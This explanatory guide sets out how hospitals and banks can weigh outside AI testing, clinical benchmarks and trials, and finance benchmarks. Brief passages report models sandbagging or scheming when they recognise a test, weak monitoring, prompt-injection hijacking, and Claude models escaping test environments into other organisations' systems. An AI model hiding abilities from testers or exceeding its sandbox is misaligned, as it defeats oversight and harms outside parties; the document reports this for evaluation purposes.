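Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as the British government's main office for overseeing frontier AI and contrasts it with CAISI, which the Trump administration was able to sideline.

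The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 shows that government testers can publish bad news, at least about a Chinese model. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop cyber exploits or carry out offensive operations. This was a useful warning for an institution that planned to run the model on its own servers, because it applied to a version the institution could obtain, but the finding was limited to hacking.

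City AM reported in September 2026 that the US government had asked to test new models first. If developers agree, AISI could have less time with a model before its release. A hospital that sees AISI named in a model's card should therefore check when the institute got access as well as what it tested.

### Testers with access inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, which is more than private testers' contracts usually give. It compared them to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR has no legal power to demand documents or order changes. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

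OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required a tester to get written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model.

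METR's review of one part of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October, shows what outside reviewers can learn from closer access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

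METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but if the main reason was the model's limited ability, that conclusion is less reassuring for each more capable model. Anthropic has released two new versions of Fable since July, so a hospital buying Fable 5.2 can't simply apply the July conclusion to it. Access also matters, because an outsider with only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

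### Models that recognise a test

All these testers face the problem that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. It might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, or it might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers who can read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, have a better chance of noticing. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, this access let assessors identify sandbagging or scheming they might otherwise have missed. However, the written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the model's answer.

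When a card reports that outsiders saw no bad behaviour, the hospital should therefore ask how realistic the test was and whether the testers looked for signs that the model had detected it. The same problem is a reason to use silent runs, because real patient records arriving in the ordinary way give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented cases do.

### The subjects that outsiders tested

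Published outside tests are mostly about a short list of dangers:

| Outside work | Main subjects | Clinical or financial work |
|---|---|---|
| Several testers on GPT-5 (2025) | Long tasks done without help, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, cyberattacks | None listed |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | General ability, cyber ability, safeguards | At most as part of general ability |
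| CAISI and AISI on Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Cyber ability | None |
| Federal tests under the June order | Cyber ability | None |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report (October 2026) | Catastrophic harm from misalignment | None |

This pattern follows from the testers' goals. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus of the office's tests for national security risks, and says the office also compares American and foreign systems. The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside assessments explicitly excludes general performance tests and checks of regulatory compliance, which are closer to what a hospital or bank needs.

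Some of the work sounds medical but doesn't test how well a model performs in healthcare. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI product, biology experts tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and judged how much it could help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring an amateur closer to making a biological weapon. OpenAI also has a Global Physician Network, but describes it as an advisory group that helps guide its work on mental health and well-being, which is different from an independent test of clinical accuracy.

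CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closest to a general comparison. It found the model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Like other general scores, this result could help a bank choose which models to try.

### Federal testing as a seal of inspection

Banks are used to regulators inspecting things on the public's behalf, so some may come to take federal testing as a sign that a model has passed inspection. A supplier might encourage this by saying in its sales material that the government tested the underlying model. Burke's article compares AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers run crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards. But a bank can't look up the standard or the results of the NSA's tests, or even a list of the models tested.

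The "covered frontier model" label could also mislead. The NSA director gives it to a model because the model is unusually good at cyber tasks, so it is a reason for more caution, not a sign that the model passed any test. A model without the label may have fallen below the threshold, or its developer may never have volunteered it. The framework apparently doesn't apply to open models.

The June order names rural hospitals and community banks as examples of critical infrastructure that should get help with cybersecurity, including access to covered models where appropriate. A community bank might receive a powerful model through a government programme and use it to look for weaknesses in its own software. If a manager then started drafting credit memos with the same model, the bank would be using it for work that the programme never examined.

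If a developer confirms in writing that CAISI or the NSA examined a particular snapshot, the bank still knows that competent people had a chance to find dangerous cyber abilities before release. The bank can ask the developer which subjects the agency covered and whether the developer changed anything as a result. The developer may not be free to answer, especially about classified work.

Government concern about a model can also affect its customers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A bank that had built its memo tool on that model would have needed another one, even if the memos were accurate. Banks therefore have reason to follow the federal programme and to ask their suppliers which other model the product could run on.

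### Grading a tester's independence

A hospital can grade an outside test with four questions:

| Question | Weaker independence | Stronger independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the tester? | The developer, which also decides whether to hire it again | A government, foundation or other body with no stake in the result |
| Who picks the tests? | The developer supplies the tests or approves each one | The tester chooses its own methods and can follow up surprises |
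| Who can redact? | The developer can remove anything it calls confidential | The developer can remove only narrow kinds of information, and the report marks the gaps |
| Who can publish a negative result? | The tester needs the developer's approval | The tester can publish after a fixed delay at most |

OpenAI's 2025 terms for outside testers are mixed. OpenAI offered to pay testers regardless of their results, and those doing independent evaluations could use their own methods within an agreed area. The biggest weakness is that OpenAI had to approve publication. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much better on this point because Anthropic has no veto. Redaction is a smaller weakness of that arrangement, since even a narrow redaction can hide the example that changed the tester's mind.

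CAISI shows why the questions need separate answers. It is publicly funded, so developers can't influence it through fees. But it relies on them to grant access voluntarily, and it no longer publishes its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers' money because their agreements restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The article argues that the added time and cost would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and staff.

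The most useful question for a reader is whether the tester can publish negative results without the developer's permission. If METR can do so and reports none, that is some evidence that it found none within its scope, but much weaker evidence if a tester needs the developer's approval. The hospital can usually find this out by asking the developer for the publication terms, even if the rest of the contract is confidential.

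Published schemes can also help in judging how deeply the outsiders looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues at AVERI (a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers) and elsewhere, proposes four "AI assurance levels". These describe how much confidence an audit can justify in a developer's claims about safety and security. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A high level would not make the audit more relevant to discharge summaries.

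### The case for testing only a few dangers

Outside testers have good reason to concentrate on catastrophic risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to find out before release, especially if the model is open, because nobody can take it back afterwards. Testing for this requires rare expertise, secure facilities and often a version of the model without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work well. If CAISI also had to cover medicine, lending and every other trade on $10 million a year, it would probably do all of them badly.

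Another reason outsiders can't test discharge summaries properly in the weeks before release is that the supplier has not yet built the new model into the hospital's product. A tester would have to invent the instructions and the connection to patient records. The hospital can test the finished product later, before anyone relies on its drafts.

These are good reasons to put catastrophic risks first, but they don't justify having no early clinical or financial tests. A modest outside test on invented patient records or company accounts could reveal gross faults by release day. Developers already give some customers early access, so they could also give it to a university hospital or an accounting research group that agrees to publish its findings. The final product's accuracy would still need local validation, but our hospital would have a better idea of which models deserved a trial.

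Some of the catastrophe testers' findings are already useful to a deployer, especially if the product can take actions as well as write text. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, which could reach the bank through borrowers' documents. The model looked potentially more robust than other Chinese open models that CAISI had tested. In the same assessment, NIST warned that people who run an open model on their own servers can get around its safeguards, so a hospital that hosts its own model can't rely on the model's refusals to prevent misuse by staff or intruders.

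Some tests have also gone wrong in ways that matter to deployers. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. A tool that drafts discharge summaries needs to read the record and write text. If the supplier also wants it to browse the web, send messages or change orders, the hospital should read what outside testers found about how the model behaves as an agent before granting those permissions.

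## Finding evidence of clinical performance

Outside testers concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a hospital that wants evidence of clinical accuracy has to look in medical research. Studies there range from tests on exam questions, which are least like real care, to trials in which clinicians use a finished product to treat real patients, which are most like it but rare. The hospital also needs to check which model each study tested, because several of the best studies cover models from 2024.

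### Exam questions

Exam scores are the easiest results to find. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on measuring harm in medical answers, cites a score of 86.5% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It also cites 95.0% for a group of models working together on PubMedQA, which asks about medical research papers.

An exam question states the relevant facts briefly and has one right answer, whereas a model writing a discharge summary must find the facts in a long record and decide what the next doctor needs to know. A poor exam score is a good reason to reject a model, but frontier models now generally score well, so a good score hardly narrows the choice. A good score is also weak evidence of safety. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions were unsafe.

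### Conversations graded by rubric

Fable 5's score of 62.7 comes from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which models write free-text replies, which are closer to what a clinician or patient would see. TechRound reports that the test's conversations come in 49 languages and that 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, reports that the doctors' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. A reply earns up to 10 points for each criterion it meets and loses points for including things it should not. The score is the net points divided by the maximum possible.

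Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the checklist gives 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 4 for using plain language. It takes off 8 for recommending an unsuitable drug. A reply that advises emergency care in plain language but also recommends the drug gets (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 30%. A reply that never mentions emergency care can get 50% by doing the other two things. *ClinConsensus* calls such scoring compensatory, because a reply's strengths make up for its failures, and instead requires replies to reach a threshold.

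Averages also hide the fact that the same model can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. To get a worst-case score, the tester asks the model each question several times and keeps only the lowest result. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that performance on HealthBench dropped by a third when measured this way. This matters for discharge summaries because the hospital would normally generate only one draft per patient, and that draft might be bad.

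The language model that grades the replies can also be wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different language models had almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The results likely differ because the HealthBench grader answers narrow questions, such as whether a reply advises emergency care, which leave less room for subjective judgment than an overall quality score.

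In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, in which the user is a clinician. *InclusionMed* (2026), a paper that uses the test, describes 525 cases, each with its own rubric written by physicians. OpenAI deliberately overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The score therefore does not estimate how well a model handles everyday questions.

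Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI adjusts scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

OpenAI ran all the tests in this table:

| Who answered | HealthBench Professional score | When OpenAI published it |
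|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 (corrected) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Physicians with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 | April 2026 |

The score for Fable 5 shows how much the procedure matters. Anthropic's card gave 66.0 for Fable 5 or its twin Mythos 5, about five points more than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains in a footnote that the company used GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusted for length. The comparison site LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's cards. A salesperson could compare Anthropic's 66.0 with Astra's 64.7 and say that Claude was ahead, but OpenAI's table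 has Astra ahead by almost four points.

Fable 5.1's score also includes answers from another model, because OpenAI used a reply from Claude Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar problem in outside tests of Fable 5. Flagged prompts got a refusal through the API (the connection software uses to reach a model), while in Anthropic's own apps the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. A hospital that runs its own tests should find out how its product records such switches, or it may credit one model with another's answers.

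The comparison with physicians also needs care. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, although anyone can download the test and rerun it. Physicians don't usually write replies to satisfy a long checklist, so their score of 43.7 may reflect the format as much as their judgement. The same article reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, 11 points more than the plain model, so a hospital should ask which score its supplier is quoting.

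OpenAI now recommends the Professional version of HealthBench for comparing frontier models because it believes differences between models' scores on the original are close to being mostly noise. Astra scored 58.3 on the original and 36.6 on a harder subset.

Stanford's *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers more of a hospital's work, including writing notes. It lists 121 medical tasks, developed with 29 clinicians, and uses 35 benchmarks to cover the main types. Among the nine models tested, DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its head-to-head comparisons and OpenAI's o3-mini won 64%. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored 0.73 to 0.85 for generating clinical notes and 0.56 to 0.72 for supporting clinical decisions. A hospital choosing a summary tool should look at the note-writing tasks before the overall ranking. The scores are from early 2025, so they are little help in choosing between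 today's models, but the list of tasks is still a good starting point for a hospital's own tests.

### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to the public in January 2026. On 23 February, *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, who wanted to find out whether the product would send people to the right level of care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

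Clinicians wrote 60 short patient stories covering 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 replies. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency level for each story: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels and badly on the lowest and highest. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. The abstract of the study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, lists diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, among the emergencies it missed.

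epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. Playing down the symptoms in the story multiplied the odds of less urgent advice by 11.7. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender. Messages about crisis support appeared inconsistently when users described suicidal thoughts.

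Each story was tested in sixteen versions, so the 52% is based on far fewer separate emergencies than the 960 replies might suggest. The stories were also complete from the start, and no real person was there to ask a follow-up question. Still, missing an emergency that a physician would recognise from the same text is a serious fault. Patient records are full of reassuring remarks, so our hospital could test whether a model gives them too much weight.

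Records also contain mistaken plans. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested. The results varied by model and by how dangerous the suggestion was. For suggestions that could kill a patient, 10 of the 21 models never consistently repeated the harmful step, so taking the majority answer from several runs would have removed every repetition by those models. Because a discharge summary tool reads clinicians' notes, the hospital could test it by putting a wrong plan in an early note, correcting it in a later one, and checking which plan appears in the summary.

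### Real patient cases and NOHARM

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, chose 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about real patients in 2023 and 2024. They took ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. For each case, specialists also picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, which gave 1,000 variants.

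The researchers then had eight language models propose things a doctor might reasonably or unreasonably do, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. Recommending an option rated 1 or omitting one rated 9 counted as a severe error. The researchers counted harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it would be, and otherwise counted it as moderate. Google's Gemini models did the grading, and on a sample of 1,410 labels they agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

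In one example from the paper, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. All the models did worse when irrelevant details changed. Even the worst model's advice was better than doing nothing, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

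These figures describe the harm that could occur if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, not how often patients were harmed. The grader was strict, and often counted an action as missing if the model only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. In a discharge summary, though, a missing follow-up appointment is an error that matters. The cases came from outpatient care, and Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to patients in hospital.

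The study also gives reasons to test the finished product. A prompt that asked for complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already tuned the tools' instructions. Wherever researchers could compare the two, typing cases into the products by hand gave worse results than automated testing. The two kinds of test took place on different dates, so updates may explain part of the difference.

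Stanford's Bio-X programme partly funded the work, and public agencies and foundations supported some of the researchers. The funders had no role in the study. Several authors also consult for AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Cheating is fairly hard because 70% of the cases are private. When the researchers deliberately trained a model on the public cases, it scored nearly perfectly on those but lower on the private ones, which revealed the cheating.

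Readers may also find older NOHARM figures. In March, ICT Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) reported severe risks in up to 22.2% of cases. The researchers changed both the benchmark and the models in it before the later figure of 24.6%, so the increase does not mean that models got worse.

### Studies with people using the model

A model's advice helps only if somebody understands it and acts on it. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this with members of the public in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from any source they would normally use. The participants read medical scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what might be wrong and what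 kind of care to seek.

When Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios directly to language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than people without a chatbot. Some of the chatbot users left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. The researchers also tested simulated patients played by language models, but the results did not predict how badly real people would do.

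Doctors should be better at this than the public. For the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US generalist physicians in April 2026 and gave each six of the cases. Every physician did two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, in varying order. The researchers graded the written plans with the same rubrics they had used for the models.

The physicians wrote better plans when they could use AI, but the gain was modest and many of them hardly used it. Those who used the provided assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with it. They often left out its good recommendations, and they still scored below the best models working alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have beaten both those plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians and the model were making different mistakes.

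The result supports our hospital's plan to have a doctor check every draft, since physicians added things that the model missed. But doctors can also remove correct material, and we can't learn how often that happens by testing the model alone.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Trials in real care are much rarer. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, includes a table of recent randomised trials and comparisons with physicians. It notes that most of these studies rely on simulated cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care.

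*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is the main exception. It reports a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o to advise clinicians, who made all the decisions. The tool ran in the background while they filled in the patient's record, and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice they could ignore, and red for a safety issue they had to look at before continuing.

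Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics, and independent physicians looked for errors in visit records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Penda's patient safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

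The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The physicians who looked for errors saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to fill in gaps such as missing vital signs, so some of the reduction in errors may be better record-keeping. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%, which fits that explanation, though a fuller history is useful in itself.

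The study also compared automated grading with physicians' grading. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group's visits, while physicians found 13% fewer. A hospital that relied only on an AI grader might have overestimated the benefit.

Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, provided most of the care, so a tool like this may help specialists less. The tool checked decisions and did not draft documents. For our hospital, the most useful finding may be how much the results depended on the rollout. Clinicians had to open an earlier version themselves, used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice. The benefit of the new version grew after Penda began actively encouraging people to use it.

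### Whether newer models have fixed the failures

The models in these studies are already old or have newer replacements:

| Study | Model or product tested | Released | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK public | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | April and May 2024 | OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT; the other two are downloadable |
| Penda clinics | GPT-4o | May 2024 | As above |
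| Triage test | ChatGPT Health | January 2026 | OpenAI has changed the models in ChatGPT |
| NOHARM physicians | GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | OpenAI has released several newer models |

There is some evidence that the bad results are out of date. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's general models went from 48.1 to 64.7 between April and September 2026. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that in June the company also claimed better health answers from GPT-5.5 Instant. By August it was replacing that model too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). A model that missed an emergency in February might well catch it now. Checking this requires running the same 60 stories through the current product, because a higher HealthBench score could come from many other kinds of improvement.

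Progress is also uneven. On HealthBench Consensus, a version limited to criteria that several physicians agreed on, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.5, possibly because the test can no longer measure improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, although chance or the substituted Opus 5 replies could explain the gap.

The argument is weakest for failures that involve people. In the Oxford study, the models could already identify the relevant condition almost 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap. Two years after GPT-4o's release, physicians using the much stronger GPT-5.4 still left out good advice. A better model might help by asking more questions or putting the most important point first, but only a study with real users can show whether it does.

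Good results don't carry over automatically either. HIT Consultant (2026) reported on the launch of OpenAI's healthcare product, built on GPT-5.2, and listed the Penda study among the product's "benchmark breakthroughs". But Penda had used GPT-4o, in a tool it spent months adapting to its clinics. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late advice was hard to use, and judged slower reasoning models less practical. A more capable but slower model could therefore make such a tool worse. Replacing the model could also change how often the tool raises red alerts, and Penda found that clinicians might start to ignore alerts if there were too many.

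A hospital can use older studies to decide what to test in a new model. Our hospital could check for missing follow-up, downplayed symptoms, and correct material that reviewers delete. It should not assume that the error rates, model rankings or size of the benefit in those studies apply to the new model.

### Clinical evidence on release day

No independent clinical results appear to have been public when Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon was released. Wu and colleagues ran their automated tests in May and June 2026, months before any of the three came out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use and cybersecurity, but none on health.

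The health scores published when GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September came from OpenAI, and some were wrong. The launch page listed a score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the health scores in the system card because it had set up the tests incorrectly, and the card now lists 64.7. The mistake made Astra look only slightly worse, but a hospital that bought the model in the first fortnight had no independent result to compare with OpenAI's.

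Independent results could arrive sooner. The Mount Sinai researchers used only 60 stories and published their results the month after ChatGPT Health came out. ARISE Network, the group behind NOHARM, runs the standing *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which tests submitted models automatically. Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask its supplier to submit the finished product to the leaderboard and share the score. The score would cover medical advice but not discharge summaries.

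## Finding evidence of performance on financial work

Banks have less to go on than hospitals. There are good, current tests of how well models analyse company accounts, and several experiments on whether models treat loan applicants unequally. But banks have published very little about what happens when their staff use a model on real customers' business. The evidence also varies a lot between uses:

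| Use | Closest public evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing company filings | Benchmarks with private questions and scores for current models | They cover listed companies with standard filings |
| Drafting credit memos | Tests of similar analyst work | No test on a bank's own borrower files |
| Deciding or advising on credit | Experiments on unequal treatment | No results on who repaid |
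| Detecting fraud | None among the main benchmarks | Everything |
| Advising customers | Simulated conversations | No real customers |
| Acting through payment or trading tools | Small simulations of other errands | No tests with real payments |

Banks usually look for fraud with purpose-built models trained on their own transactions. A frontier model is more likely to help an investigator read documents and write up a case, and the main finance benchmarks don't cover that either.

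### Questions about company filings

The best-documented test is the one on which Fable 5 scored 56.31 in June. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* describes 927 questions set at the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. In one, the model must rank large US banks by how much capital they hold above the regulatory minimum. The model has two hours per question and six tools: a search of US company filings, a web search, a tool that opens web pages, another that searches the opened pages, a calculator and a record of share prices.

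Each question has a list of weighted checks, and an answer that fails any of the checks marked as "dealbreakers" gets zero. Suppose a dealbreaker carries half the weight and two other checks carry a quarter each. An answer that passes the dealbreaker and one other check gets 75%, while one that fails only the dealbreaker gets zero. Under HealthBench's scoring, the second answer would still earn points for the two checks it passed. The stricter rule is closer to how a credit officer would treat a memo with the wrong debt figure.

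The overall score hides large differences between types of question. In June the best models scored above 70% on earnings analysis and general questions about filings. They scored 45–50% on reconciling official profit figures with companies' adjusted ones, a task credit analysts do constantly. No model scored above 23% on financial modelling or on questions about the prices of past takeovers. The strongest models got only about 46% of all questions completely right.

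Language models grade the answers, and the answer key can be debatable. In one published example, the model being tested was asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. It answered that the company as a whole did not but some of its local plans did, citing an $87.5 million rebate in Missouri. It scored 60 because the key required the answer to state that Centene owed no rebate in either year. If the Missouri payment was real, a careful analyst might prefer the model's answer to the key.

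Newer scores are on version 2.1 of the test. These are results that Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* listed by late November 2026, along with two related tests, one on modelling company earnings and one on tax:

| Model | Finance Agent v2.1 | Earnings Modeling Bench v1.1 | Tax Agent Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | 77.38% | 32.09% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | 76.46% | 54.89% |
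| Qwen 4 Max | 66.68% | 70.83% | 40.35% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.96% | 73.33% | 15.17% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 76.03% on the earnings test. In June, Vals AI based its published Finance Agent scores on 450 private questions, which gives a margin of error of up to 4.6 points. Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, but a one-point lead still isn't a good reason for a bank to choose Fable over Neon. The tax scores are much further apart, and the model that leads the first column would be a poor choice for a bank that wants help with tax.

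Scores from different versions of Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark aren't directly comparable. Fable 5 scored 56.31% in June and Fable 5.2 scored 69.47% in November, but this doesn't show that the model improved by 13 points, because Vals AI changed the judges and revised the questions and scoring rules in between. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct for the change, since Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 58.59% on version 2 to 67.85% on version 2.1, while Gemini 4 Argon rose only from 65.40% to 67.66%. An earlier change lowered scores instead. Claude Opus 4.7 led *Finance Agent v1.1* with 64.37% in May, and a month later no model reached 58% on the harder version 2. A supplier that quotes a Finance Agent score should say which version it comes from.

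Some suppliers may still quote FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions about company filings. It dates from the GPT-4 era and doesn't help in choosing between current models.

Models do much better when given the right page. For ClaimBench, Vals AI edited sentences from annual reports, for example changing "less established" to "more established", and asked models whether an excerpt from the report supported each of 1,960 claims. The language models got between 99.2% and 100% right. Our bank could use a model this way to check a finished memo against its sources, although the claims in a real memo often draw on several documents and are harder to check.

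All this evidence concerns listed companies, but the bank's borrower may be a family firm with unaudited accounts and a scanned lease. The bank's product will also have different tools. If the bank rents an open model, the choice of host matters too. Vals AI found that models generally scored about the same through hosting companies as through their developers' own services, but Kimi K3 scored 60.6% on legal tasks through one host and 75.8% through its developer.

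### Whole pieces of work

Two sets of tests use tasks about as large as writing a credit memo, which runs to several pages. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, including finance and insurance. According to *GDPval* (2025), the tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. An expert ranks the model's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. One early task, reported in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, was to survey the competitors in last-mile delivery for an investment bank.

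Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* put the top GDPval score at 74% in February 2026, averaged over all occupations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* listed financial managers among those on whose work the first models did worse. A bank should therefore ask for the finance results alone, though there may be too few finance tasks to give a precise score. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, or about 30 per occupation if OpenAI spread them evenly, so its five finance occupations would have about 150 tasks and a margin of error of up to 8 points. The public subset of 220 tasks mentioned in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, 2026) would include only about 25 finance tasks, with a margin of nearly 20 points.

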